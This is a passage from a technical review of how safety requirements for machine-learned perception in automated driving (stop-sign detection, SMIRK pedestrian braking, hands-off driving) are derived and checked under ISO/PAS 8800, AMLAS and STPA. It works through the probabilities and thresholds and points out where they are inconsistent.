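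But misses of the same sign in different frames are rarely independent. Suppose one sign in twenty is behind branches, and the network never recognises those signs but recognises all others in every frame. It detects signs in 95% of frames, so it meets SR1, yet the car misses 50 signs in 1,000 miles instead of one. A network that meets SR1 can therefore miss almost no signs or 50 times too many, depending on how its misses cluster.

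Hawkins mentions that the system architect can specify how many frames of detection the car needs per sign, but SR1 doesn't include that number. A version that did might require the component to detect at least 999 of every 1,000 signs in 95% of their frames. For each of those signs, the network could miss two of 57 frames.

The 80-metre distance is easier to check. With one second to react and comfortable braking at 2 m/s², a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) needs 16 + 64 = 80 metres to stop. On a faster road, it would have to brake harder or detect the sign from further away. Hawkins lists the car's top speed and its worst-case braking as the assumptions behind this distance, so a reviewer would know what to ask for.

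SR2 exists because a car that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. Where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This can be read in two ways, which need different tests. On the first reading, the component must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of these frames. That allows false detections in almost 1% of them, or about one every ten seconds at ten frames a second. On the second, it must never report a non-existent sign with a confidence above 99%. That allows any number of false detections at 98% confidence, and whether they matter depends on the confidence at which the car acts.

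Clustering also matters for false alarms. If the car brakes only after five detections in a row, independent false alarms at 1% per frame would make it brake about once in 280,000 hours. But a network that mistakes an advertising board for a stop sign will probably do so in many consecutive frames. The same 1% rate could come from about six such boards an hour, each visible for 57 frames, and the car could brake for each one.

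### What an average precision of 0.90 allows

MLR1 replaces all three safety requirements with one score, mean average precision. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence. Engineers vary the minimum confidence at which a box counts and, at each setting, record the recall (the share of real signs that the detector finds) and the precision (the share of its boxes that are right). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A box is right if it overlaps the true box enough, usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The "mean" is an average over classes of object, so it makes no difference for stop signs alone.

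Hawkins treats the score as a weighted assessment of the safety requirements SR1, SR2 and SR3, with a threshold that represents an acceptable trade-off. But each requirement is a separate limit, and in a combined score a good result on one can offset a breach of another.

In the simplest case, a detector finds 90% of signs, never finds the other 10% and draws no false boxes. Its average precision is exactly 0.90, which meets MLR1, but the detector fails SR1.

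For false alarms, the result depends on the share of test images that contain a sign. Suppose half the images contain a sign, and the detector finds every sign with a precision of 0.90. It draws one false box for every nine correct ones, so it raises a false alarm in about 11% of the images without a sign, which is 11 times the limit in the first reading of SR2. On the road, only about 5% of frames contain a sign, so false boxes would outnumber correct ones by about two to one.

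SR3, which allows a position error of up to 1.2 metres, is the hardest requirement to check from the score. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree view, a sign 75 centimetres across is about 16 pixels wide at 80 metres. If the system judges distance from the size of the box, a box one pixel too small puts the sign more than five metres too far away. That box still has an IoU of about 0.88, well above the common threshold of 0.5. Keeping the distance error within 1.2 metres would take an IoU of about 0.97 or another source of distance, such as lidar. The overlap test is stricter than SR3 for sideways errors. A box 30 centimetres to one side has an IoU of 0.43 and counts as wrong, although SR3 allows four times that error.

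Hawkins asks the team to justify the threshold by calculating distances and showing that a box that fails the overlap test also breaks SR3. This would show that MLR1 is no stricter than necessary. But the team needs to know that MLR1 is strict enough, so it has to show the converse, that every box that breaks SR3 also fails the overlap test.

A simpler solution is to give the model three requirements, one for each safety requirement, and use average precision only to compare candidate models. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) also criticizes the usual metrics, arguing that they prevent a realistic evaluation, and proposes eight categories of error.

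MLR2 applies the 0.90 score to six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. Each feature has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. The network could score 0.95 in nine conditions and 0.45 in a tenth and still average 0.90, so the requirement needs to state that the score applies to each condition separately. Levels such as "med" rain also need to be defined by a measurement, or two test teams will disagree about which images count.

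For verification, Hawkins adds the standard that the component must be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. Hawkins presents this as satisfying MLR2, but MLR2 doesn't mention human drivers, and nothing in the example shows that they achieve 0.90. If the team means to hold the network to that standard, it is missing from the requirements.

### SMIRK's limit on repeated misses

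Borg and colleagues gave the pedestrian-braking demonstrator SMIRK six numerical performance requirements instead of one combined score. They adapted several of them from work by Gauerhof and colleagues on a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images that it had never seen. These are the results for the whole component, including the second network, which rejects images unlike the training data:

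| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |
| Images processed per second | At least 10 | Met in simulation |

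The fourth row limits how far misses may cluster. It requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the component misses no pedestrian in more than one image. A network that missed one pedestrian in twenty every time that pedestrian appeared would fail about 5% of sequences, so this requirement would rule out such a network, which SR1 allows. It would still allow a network that missed one pedestrian in a hundred in the same way.

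SMIRK fails this requirement as worded. Borg and colleagues report it as met, but their results tables use a limit of 3% where the requirement implies 1%. They don't explain the difference, which changes the result from a fail to a pass. An inconsistency like this is easy to overlook in a safety case with 34 separate pieces of evidence.

The second network causes the failure. Without it, only 0.13% of sequences have more than one miss. Adding it cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Once the second network rejects an object, the system keeps rejecting it, so the misses are consecutive.

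The test images contained three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounts for 92% of the additional misses, perhaps because nobody in the training images looked like him. The overall percentages, 94.4% and 3.2%, do not reveal this. If the team had applied the limit on sequences as written, they would have had a reason to check the results for each figure.

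SMIRK's tests also show that errors in the image don't always correspond to errors on the road. Borg and colleagues count a box that overlaps a pedestrian too little as a false detection, even though braking for that pedestrian would be right. SMIRK also braked at the first opportunity in all 25 of the main simulated pedestrian scenarios, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the pedestrian started only 15 and 20 metres in front of the car.

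### Justifying the step: AMLAS

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York and described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The first two of the method's six stages deal with requirements.

In stage 1, the team decides which safety requirements belong to the ML component. These requirements don't yet mention any type of model or metric. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The team also considers the rest of the system, so a second sensor or an attentive driver may reduce what the ML component has to achieve.

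In stage 2, the team translates these into requirements on the model, which must always include some on performance (how well the model does) and some on robustness (how well it copes with variation). In the crossing example, the model must place a person within 5 pixels of their actual position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do both in all the defined lighting conditions and regardless of the person's pose.

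A team can check, for example, whether the 5-pixel limit meets a requirement given in centimetres. SMIRK's camera is 752 pixels wide and covers 45 degrees, so 5 pixels at 80 metres correspond to about 44 centimetres sideways. On that camera, the pixel limit would therefore meet SMIRK's 50-centimetre limit for sideways errors, but it would not show whether errors in distance are acceptable.

The team then has to validate the model requirements against the intent of the allocated ones. Hawkins and colleagues name two common approaches:

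- **Review.** Domain experts read the documents and judge whether the requirements will deliver safe operation. When Borg and colleagues held a formal review of SMIRK's requirements, it led to two new ones, that the component identify pedestrians whatever their size and whatever their appearance.
- **Simulation.** The team builds a system that obeys the model requirements and observes what happens in a set of scenarios.

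Simulation could be a severe test of a requirement if the team deliberately simulated a poor model that still met the requirement. For SR1, the team could simulate a detector that never detects one stop sign in twenty and detects the rest perfectly. The simulated car would drive through 5% of stop signs, so the team would know before training a model that SR1 was too weak.

Hawkins and colleagues also warn against relying on a single measure, because a system can then pass its acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. MLR1 is hard to reconcile with this warning, even though Hawkins is AMLAS's first author and wrote the stop-sign example alone. AMLAS explains what a team must justify, but not how to calculate the numbers. It also assumes that the allocated safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for their correctness to the safety case for the whole system.

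In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues applied the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle to a robot arm that must stop when a person comes near. They found it impossible to derive definite safety requirements on the model's performance, and recommend starting with an incomplete specification and improving it with each round of testing. Their approach is reasonable for setting exact values, but the flaws in SR1 and MLR1 are logical, so a team can find them without waiting for test results.

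### A linking argument from crashes to frames

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate the relation between a crash rate and a per-frame error rate. It points out that published safety cases tend to make claims about the vehicle and the network without connecting them. The paper's argument divides the permitted chance of a crash due to misperception among hazardous scenarios. For each scenario, it multiplies how often the scenario occurs by how often the network then makes a hazardous series of errors and by how often such a series ends in a crash.

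Their case study concerns a lidar-based detector in a car that travels at up to 40 km/h. In the scenario, the detector misses a stopped car ahead.

1. **Find out how many misses are dangerous.** Physics and simulation show that the worst-case interruption in braking is dangerous after 0.48 seconds, which is five frames at ten frames a second. The tracking software only loses an object after nine consecutive misses. It therefore takes at least 14 missed frames to cause a crash.
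2. **Measure the misses in single frames.** The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. After allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence, the upper bounds are 6.7% and 11.0%.
3. **Calculate the chance of 14 or more misses.** The longest approach lasts 55 frames. If misses are independent, the chance is at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighting these by how common crowds are gives 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach.
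4. **Multiply by the exposure.** Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres, which makes the probability of a crash at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

That last figure looks small because it is a probability per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, it comes to about one crash every 125 hours. This rate is an upper bound because the calculation uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including a stopped car at every junction and a crash after any 14 misses. It still shows why a team should write the unit next to every probability.

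Almost 90% of the bound comes from crowded scenes. The detector did slightly better in them, but 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Putting the measured rates into the formula gives about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, some 170 times lower than the bound. Testing more crowded scenes may therefore be the most efficient way to improve the bound, which the team can see from the calculation but could not see from an average precision.

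The calculation is weak because it assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that if the detector misses an unusual car in one frame, it will probably miss that car in every frame. If it never recognises one in 1,000 stopped cars, the chance of a hazardous series of misses is at least 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the calculated bound. The per-frame miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, which would hardly change the result of the test in step 2. Salay and colleagues suggest a separate formula for unusual cars, but this helps only if the team knows which cars are unusual.

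The argument is more explicit about completeness than the stop-sign example. For each scenario, the team has to show that the list of dangerous error patterns covers every misperception that could cause a crash. The case study does this only for missed detections and assumes that the detector gets the position and speed of a detected car right. The total also includes a separate term for crashes outside all the listed scenarios, which the case study leaves blank. Salay and colleagues mention one possible basis for that term, a set of US pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6%. But those crashes happened to human drivers, and an automated car may crash in ways that people don't.

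### Starting from what the controller needs

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, propose deriving the perception requirement from the software that uses its output. In computer science, the weakest precondition of a program is the least demanding condition on its input that still guarantees a given result. Let S be the set of safe states of the car and its surroundings. The weakest precondition wp(controller)(S) is then the set of all perception outputs for which the controller keeps the car safe, and the requirement is:

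for every state x in S, perception(x) is in wp(controller)(S).

The earlier braking example shows what requirements this might produce. At 50 km/h, the car needs 26.2 metres to stop, including the delay before the brakes act. Suppose the controller brakes as soon as perception reports a pedestrian within 40 metres. To avoid a collision, perception must make that report before the true distance falls below 26.2 metres. It can therefore overstate the distance by up to 13.8 metres, or miss the pedestrian for almost a second after the car comes within 40 metres. At ten frames a second, that allows eight misses in a row.

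A limit on repeated misses, which SR1 lacks, thus follows directly from the braking distance. The calculation also shows which errors matter. For this controller, SMIRK's 50-centimetre limit would be much stricter than necessary along the road, but it might not be sideways, because a small error in that direction can change whether the pedestrian is judged to be in the car's path. To limit ghost braking as well, S would have to include the cars behind.

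The requirement depends on the controller. If a new version waits until the pedestrian is 30 metres away, to make the ride smoother, the tolerance for overstated distance shrinks from 13.8 metres to 3.8. Existing evidence about perception remains valid only if the new controller can handle every output that the old one could. (Rueß and Burton print this condition the other way round, with the new set inside the old one. The example shows why that can't be right: the new controller accepts fewer outputs, so a network that was good enough before may now be too inaccurate.)

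Rueß and Burton describe these as initial ideas that still need testing on real systems. The requirement covers every safe state, and no trained network will satisfy it in all of them, so they suggest a probabilistic version. Engineers would also need a mathematical model of the controller and of S. The method only describes what perception must report when a pedestrian is there, and doesn't define what a pedestrian looks like.

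### Test hours in place of a probability

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the draft of ISO/PAS 8800, has a subclause on refining requirements "to manage uncertainty". In the earlier example from Mickle and Nelson, 10⁸ hours without a double miss (two consecutive misses of a nearby pedestrian), plus a diversity requirement, replace a limit of 10⁻⁶ double misses per hour. (The exponents disappear in plain-text copies of the slides, which leaves "108 hours". That can't be the intended figure, because 108 hours without a double miss would only show a rate below about 0.03 per hour.)

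If double misses occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 5% gives λ = 3/T, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence. For a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, T is three million hours:

| Hours without a double miss | Rate shown at 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 cars driving nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | Below 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour | 10 hours |
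| 3 × 10⁶ | Below 10⁻⁶ per hour | 125 days |
| 10⁸ | Below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | More than 11 years |

The test is therefore much stricter than the requirement it replaces. A network that just met the original limit would have about 100 double misses in 10⁸ hours and practically no chance of passing. To have a 95% chance of passing, a network would need a true double-miss rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, roughly 2,000 times lower than the original limit. A team using these numbers would reject networks that meet its original limit.

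Even a test this long can show too little about conditions that are rare in it, so the diversity of the test also matters. If snow makes up 1% of the test, the network has driven only 10⁶ hours in snow, which shows a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour there and isn't enough for the original limit. The same is true of any condition that takes up less than 3% of the hours, including most unusual kinds of pedestrian. The team would have to test such conditions separately or argue that they make no difference to the network.

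It is also unclear why two misses should be the limit. If a nearby pedestrian is in view 1% of the time and misses are independent, a rate of 10⁻⁶ double misses per hour allows the network to miss about one frame in 19,000. SMIRK's pedestrian detector missed about one in 700 in simple simulated scenes, even without the second network. Yet the braking example tolerates eight misses in a row, and the stopped-car scenario becomes dangerous only after 14. If a team first worked out how many misses its car can tolerate, it could set a limit that is easier to meet and justify.

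## How does preventing functional insufficiencies add requirements?

The limits on missed frames and position errors for SMIRK and the stop-sign detector refine what the vehicle team asked for. But a trained network can also fail in ways the vehicle team didn't name. For example, SMIRK had no requirement about construction workers, yet one simulated construction worker accounted for 92% of the misses that its second network added.

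ISO/PAS 8800 allows many requirements that don't come from the vehicle team. Mickle and Nelson list eight kinds of AI safety requirement, and only two refine requirements from the ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 work. The other six come from general properties of AI systems, from influencing factors, from insufficiencies in the data, the design or the requirements, and from field data. Under the tracing rule, a team can link such a requirement to a potential insufficiency when the requirement has no outside source.

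### From root cause to hazard

To find these insufficiencies, ISO/PAS 8800 provides a causal model, which ISO describes as the basis for deriving safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. An example in UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, from a testing and certification company, shows the chain of causes and effects:

1. **Root cause.** The specification is insufficient, so the training data contains no examples of a certain animal.
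2. **Triggering condition.** That animal is on the road.
3. **AI error.** The network misses the animal or classifies it as something else.
4. **Hazardous behaviour.** The car drives on and may hit it.

A requirement can break this chain at several points. The team could require animals in the training data, or require the network to flag objects it doesn't recognise. It could also ask the vehicle team to make the car brake for any large object, however the network classifies it.

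Mickle and Nelson describe the insufficiencies of an AI model as systematic errors, so they recur under the same conditions, unlike a random hardware failure. They give three groups of root causes, each with its own clause in ISO/PAS 8800. All three can produce the same symptom. Here is how each might cause a network to miss small children:

| Root cause | Clause | Why the network misses children | Requirement it could add |
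|---|---|---|---|
| Data, such as the collection strategy | 11 | The recording cars never drove past a school | Collect images near schools |
| Design, such as the optimisation of model parameters | 10 | Training gives little weight to small figures in the image | Limit the miss rate separately for small figures |
| Requirement specification | 9 | The specification defines pedestrians as at least 1.4 metres tall | Detect pedestrians of any height |

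An error can belong to both groups. In UL Solutions' example, the data lacks an animal because the specification was insufficient. Adding pictures of the animal without correcting the specification fixes this network, but the next data set collected to the same specification will have the same gap.

### The twelve properties in Annex D

The causal model helps once a team suspects a weakness. Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 lists twelve safety-related properties that a team can use to decide where to look for weaknesses. The table gives the scope of each property, as Mickle and Nelson reproduce it, and an example question about pedestrian braking.

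| Property | Scope | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Model, system | Do a few raindrops on the lens change the answer? |
| Generalisation | Model, system | Does the network recognise people unlike those in its training images? |
| Reliability | Model, system | Does it perform as well at the end of a long drive as at the start? |
| Predictability | Model, system | Can engineers tell in advance where it will do badly? |
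| Bias and fairness | Model, overall system | Does it miss wheelchair users more often than people on foot? |
| Resilience | Overall system, organisation | How does the function recover after a run of bad images? |
| Controllability | Overall system, organisation | Can the driver override the braking? |
| Distributional shift over time | Overall system | Will new kinds of scooter confuse it? |
| Explainability | Process | Can engineers find out why it missed someone? |
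| Alignment | Process | Does training reward what the vehicle team actually wants? |
| Justified design decisions | Process | Is there a recorded reason for choosing this network? |
| Maintainability | Organisation, process | Can the company retrain it without losing old abilities? |

If the answer to a question is bad or unknown, the team probably needs a requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 defines safety as the absence of physical injury or damage to health, so a fairness requirement counts as a safety requirement only if unequal performance could hurt someone, as it clearly could hurt wheelchair users.

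The checklist's entries are general. "Robustness" may lead the team to ask "robust to what?", but the entry doesn't mention low sun or fog, so the team still has to find the triggering conditions.

An entry on the list may also come with little guidance. Alignment is listed, but Feakins and colleagues consider the document's brief guidance on it incomplete for language models in cars, and they describe the ethical frameworks it suggests as untested in safety-critical domains. The list also classifies alignment as a property of the process, so a team could address it with a rule about how to train the model and never require the model to obey a driver who asks to stop.

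### Five limitations of perception networks

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* criticises the list for being too broad for perception. The paper instead uses five limitations: poor generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Efficiency concerns whether the network runs fast enough on the car's hardware, and plausibility concerns whether it reports impossible things. Neither is among the twelve properties, though the paper credits ISO/PAS 8800 as a whole with covering efficiency. SMIRK needed requirements for both: it had to process at least ten images per second and must not report pedestrians in mid-air.

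The study covered a camera-based perception module in a car at Level 3 or above. It applied both the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 and the threat analysis from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 to each limitation.

The hazard analysis produced one hazard and one safety goal for each limitation. For efficiency, the hazard is that a late response from perception stops the car from braking or steering in time, and the goal is to deliver the information within safety-critical deadlines. The threat analysis covered nine ways an attacker might exploit the limitations. The researchers rated five high risk, three medium and one low. All five high-risk threats exploit poor generalisation or poor robustness. In one of them, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road.

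Treating accidental failures and attacks together seems sensible, because the same weakness in the network can lead to either. But the results are far from finished requirements. One goal is to ensure reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios", with no numerical target or test method. The researchers rely on their own judgement for the ratings. They also apply ISO 26262's hazard analysis to weaknesses that involve no fault, which extends the standard beyond the malfunctions it was meant for.

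The paper distinguishes limitations caused by data or training, which developers can often fix, from limitations inherent in the type of network. These two categories match the data and design groups fairly well, but neither covers the third group, requirement specification. A team that worked only from these two categories could keep improving its network without ever questioning the network's requirements.

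### Hands-off driving: one requirement becomes nine

The Qualcomm example in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* is the most detailed public derivation of this kind discussed here. The hazard is again that the car offers hands-off driving on a road that resembles the adjacent motorway but is not one. The driver remains responsible for the car throughout.

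The engineers first rated unintended activation under ISO 26262. They chose S2 for severity (severe injuries, survival probable), E2 for exposure (low probability) and C2 for controllability (normally controllable). These ratings give QM, which is below the lowest ASIL. For the safety goal, they entered "Not safety relevant" because they held the driver responsible for activating the function in a safe place.

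They then assessed the same situation under ISO 21448, again with severity S2 and controllability C2. This standard doesn't use exposure to screen out hazards. As the engineers apply it, any hazard with severity and controllability above zero needs an assessment of the remaining risk. So a hazard that is screened out under ISO 26262 because it is rare can still require action under ISO 21448.

The QM rating also depends on the choice of C2, since C3 would have given ASIL A. The paper gives a reason to choose C3 when it says that drivers may not know which conditions the function needs. A driver who doesn't know that the function is on the wrong road would have difficulty correcting it.

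For the sake of the example, the engineers assume that the remaining risk is too high. They therefore add a requirement that the system use "diverse sensing procedures" to keep the vehicle inside its ODD. From this they derive nine requirements on the module that checks the car's location:

| No. | Source | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ODD requirement | Combine GPS, camera and radar in real time |
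| 2 | Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy with GPS errors up to 5 m, moderate camera noise and light to moderate bad weather |
| 3 | Reliability | Classify inside or outside the ODD with at least 99% accuracy, and at most one false classification in ten hours |
| 4 | Bias and fairness | Accuracy varies by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between dry and wet roads |
| 5 | Safety analysis | Calculate an "inside ODD" confidence score at least 5 times a second; below 0.80, request a driver alert and controlled slowing within 100 ms |
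| 6 | Insufficiency: poor calibration | Check every 10 minutes; if the camera is off by over 2 pixels or GPS by over 10 m, recalibrate or switch sensors |
| 7 | Insufficiency: gradual drift | If position drifts over 3 m in 30 seconds, alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less |
| 8 | On-board measures | Combine sensor data at least 10 times a second; reweight the sensors if one is silent for over 200 ms; limit speed and alert the driver if confidence is below 0.75 for over 100 ms |
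| 9 | Off-board measures | Update the map every 24 hours; otherwise no full autonomy without an offline map that overlaps by at least 95% |

The derivation makes a vague requirement much more specific, and a test engineer could start work on most of the rows. Only the first requirement restates the ODD requirement directly, which shows how much sources other than refinement can add.

### Which of the thresholds are justified?

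The engineers don't derive any of these numbers from the hazard. Some look reasonable, such as the 3-metre drift, which is slightly less than the width of a typical US motorway lane. Others are hard to reconcile with each other or with the risk target.

- **Accuracy and false classifications (3).** At five classifications a second, ten hours contain 180,000 of them. An accuracy of 99% allows 1,800 errors, but the second limit allows one. If "one false classification" means one unbroken episode, a single error could last six minutes, or 12 kilometres at 120 km/h, and satisfy both limits.
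- **Variation between areas (4).** If requirement 3 holds in every area, the accuracies all lie between 99% and 100% and can't differ by more than one point. The 2% limit therefore has an effect only if the 99% is an average or doesn't apply on wet roads.
- **Confidence (5 and 8).** If both scores are the same, confidence falls below 0.80 before it reaches 0.75, so the car will already have requested the stronger response when requirement 8 asks for a weaker one.

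If the score is an accurate probability, the 0.80 threshold lets the car continue hands-off with a one-in-five chance of being on the wrong road. If the score isn't accurate, the threshold means little. None of the nine requires anyone to check how well the score matches reality.

At 100 km/h, requirement 3 allows one false classification every 1,000 kilometres. The paper's target of one undesired event per million kilometres can then be met only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to such an event. Validation could show whether this holds, but the engineers give no reason to expect it. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes a breakdown of vehicle risk, which the example lacks.

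*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour for a lane-centring function. The car is 1.8 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane, so it has 0.95 metres on each side when centred. The paper uses the space in which the car can safely drive to derive a limit of 0.66 metres on the error in the car's estimated sideways position. Perception may exceed this limit for at most 143 frames in a row. The paper then derives limits for the network, including an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

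Their reasoning has problems, but a reader can find them because there is a calculation to check, unlike with the Qualcomm thresholds. The calculation for accuracy gives 0.973, which they lower to 0.889 in view of other safety measures in the design and test results, without showing how. The 0.973 is also doubtful. It can be reproduced by multiplying 143 per-frame error probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before, but after about 75 frames the values exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities.

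### Are the nine complete?

Functional insufficiencies produced two requirements, and every other source in the table produced exactly one. This suggests that the engineers were illustrating each source rather than trying to derive every possible requirement from it, which fits their description of the example as a proof of concept. Nine of the twelve properties and the input space definition produced no requirements. Distributional shift, for instance, might have led to a requirement about new road layouts.

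Besides the gap for a GPS error of 7 metres, at least three things are missing:

- **A separate limit on false "inside" results.** The hazard arises when the module wrongly places the car on the motorway. Requirement 3 counts this error the same as the opposite one, which merely withholds the function. The paper itself calls for cautious rules on activation that minimise false "inside" results, but none of the nine sets a condition for offering hands-off driving in the first place.
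- **Anything about learning.** The engineers traced the hazard back through a tree of causes and found that a hidden problem in what the network had learned could contribute. Yet both requirements from functional insufficiencies concern calibration and drift, which would also matter for hand-written software.
- **Protection from the safety measures.** Requirement 7 slows the car to 10 km/h or less. If this happens on a motorway because of a GPS fault, a lorry behind could hit the car.

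### STPA: starting from unsafe actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) could have exposed two of these omissions. The Qualcomm engineers mention it as one possible method of safety analysis. It starts from control actions, not from a list of known weaknesses in networks. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes four steps, which work backward from harm:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and set safety constraints.
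2. Draw the control structure, including the controllers, what they control and the feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask whether a hazard could arise if it is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short.
4. Ask why each unsafe action might occur, then change the controllers or add new ones and repeat the analysis.

In hands-off driving, "offer the function" is a control action, and step 3 is to ask what happens if the car offers it in the wrong place. "Slow to 10 km/h" is another control action, and asking the same question about it leads to the lorry scenario.

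Step 4 can produce requirements on perception. The software in the Tempe crash, for example, discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier movement whenever it reclassified her. An analyst who asked why braking might be late could have required the software to keep an object's movement history when it reclassifies the object. The analyst would have been less likely to arrive at that requirement from "robustness" or "predictability" on a checklist.

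Annex E of ISO/PAS 8800 contains a worked STPA example. In ISO's 2024 draft, the annex's headings start with the purpose and scope of the analysis, then closely follow the last three STPA steps, and end with safety measures. Like Annex D, Annex E is only informative.

Several researchers have applied STPA to learned perception. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) covers 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023. In one, Celik and colleagues used STPA to derive requirements for an ML-based perception component. These requirements address triggering conditions for the component's performance limits and are linked to properties of the component such as its performance. In another, Kaneko and colleagues modelled a whole driving system around a neural network and analysed how the network interacts with the other parts. Patel and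 colleagues also note that the results of some SOTIF methods vary because the methods rely on expert knowledge, which limits how far another team can reuse the results.

In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems*, Zimmermann (2022) tested how well STPA suits a real driving system, the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot from the start-up Comma AI. Zimmermann modelled its control structure and looked for unsafe versions of braking, acceleration, steering and driver alerts, and of the planned acceleration and steering that one module passes on.

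In step 4, Zimmermann found it hard to express the network's behaviour as scenarios that lead to a loss, because the network is a black box. Behaviour that changes over time and doesn't lead directly to a loss was a particular problem. An analyst can easily write "the network misses the car ahead", but this describes the AI error without identifying its root cause. The team needs to know the root cause before it can choose between better data, a different design and a new requirement.

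The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found a similar limit across the literature. All the studies it covered treated a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis, and most considered only the system's operation after deployment. Data and design errors occur earlier and inside the component, so these studies would tend to miss them. The survey proposes a version of STPA called DeepSTPA and demonstrates it on cases including an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Kou and colleagues later extended STPA to developers' decisions, which also addresses the focus on operation after deployment.

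Zimmermann suggests using the results of STPA to build a monitor that replaces the network's unsafe commands with safe ones, but leaves evaluating it to future work. The monitor would work even if nobody knew why the network had chosen a command. It would also add requirements, because it would need to recognise an unsafe command without relying on the same faulty perception as the network. For example, it could check the radar before letting the car release the brakes.

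## How does completeness carry over to the training and test data?

The training set takes the place of a detailed specification for a learned component, so a requirement to detect signs in heavy rain must also become a requirement that the training set include images of heavy rain. A condition missing from the training data is a gap in the specification. The test data needs requirements too, because testing without images of heavy rain can't reveal that the network fails in those conditions.

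### What clause 11 requires

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 deals with data. As Hawkins lists its requirements, a team must define a lifecycle for its datasets and analyse them for insufficiencies that could violate an AI safety requirement. Its dataset requirements must address those insufficiencies and specify countermeasures, and the team must ensure traceability between the dataset requirements and the AI safety requirements. Mickle and Nelson give the order of work:

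1. Understand the AI system, including its safety requirements and input space.
2. Carry out a dataset safety analysis, which looks for insufficiencies, their causes and their consequences.
3. Write dataset requirements that reduce the resulting risks.
4. Check the quality of those requirements against clause 6 of ISO 26262-8.

Step 4 could matter a great deal, because clause 6 includes the criterion that each level of requirements fully implement the level above. If that criterion applies to this step, a team would have to check from every AI safety requirement down to the data. But it is unclear whether it applies, because Mickle and Nelson mention only tracing and updating under this step, and ISO's public preview shows only the headings of clause 11.

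A dataset insufficiency is a shortfall in one of the safety properties the team has chosen to consider. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine such properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A complete dataset has all its data elements filled in and covers the input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. For example, a dataset without night images is incomplete if the car will drive at night.

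One method of dataset safety analysis is HAZOP, in which experts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. For stop signs, they might find "no images at night", "fewer images in heavy rain" and "wrong label on a damaged sign". Each finding needs a countermeasure, such as collecting more images.

Some of the sample requirements in Abbaspour and colleagues show how easily a data requirement can miss its purpose. One sets a minimum of 10,000 fully annotated images, which 10,000 nearly identical frames would satisfy. Another limits how much of a pedestrian can be hidden to 70%. This permits a dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view but excludes an image of a child 80% hidden behind a parked van. For completeness, the team would need to require a minimum number of such hard cases.

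### The stop-sign data requirements

Hawkins derives five data requirements from the two model requirements for the stop-sign detector, and describes how the team checked each one:

| Requirement | What it asks for | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| DR1 (relevance) | Images representative of those from the vehicle's camera | The camera was different, but had comparable performance and the same resolution |
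| DR2 (relevance) | Only road signs found in the UK | The images came from Germany, so the team removed those with signs not used in the UK |
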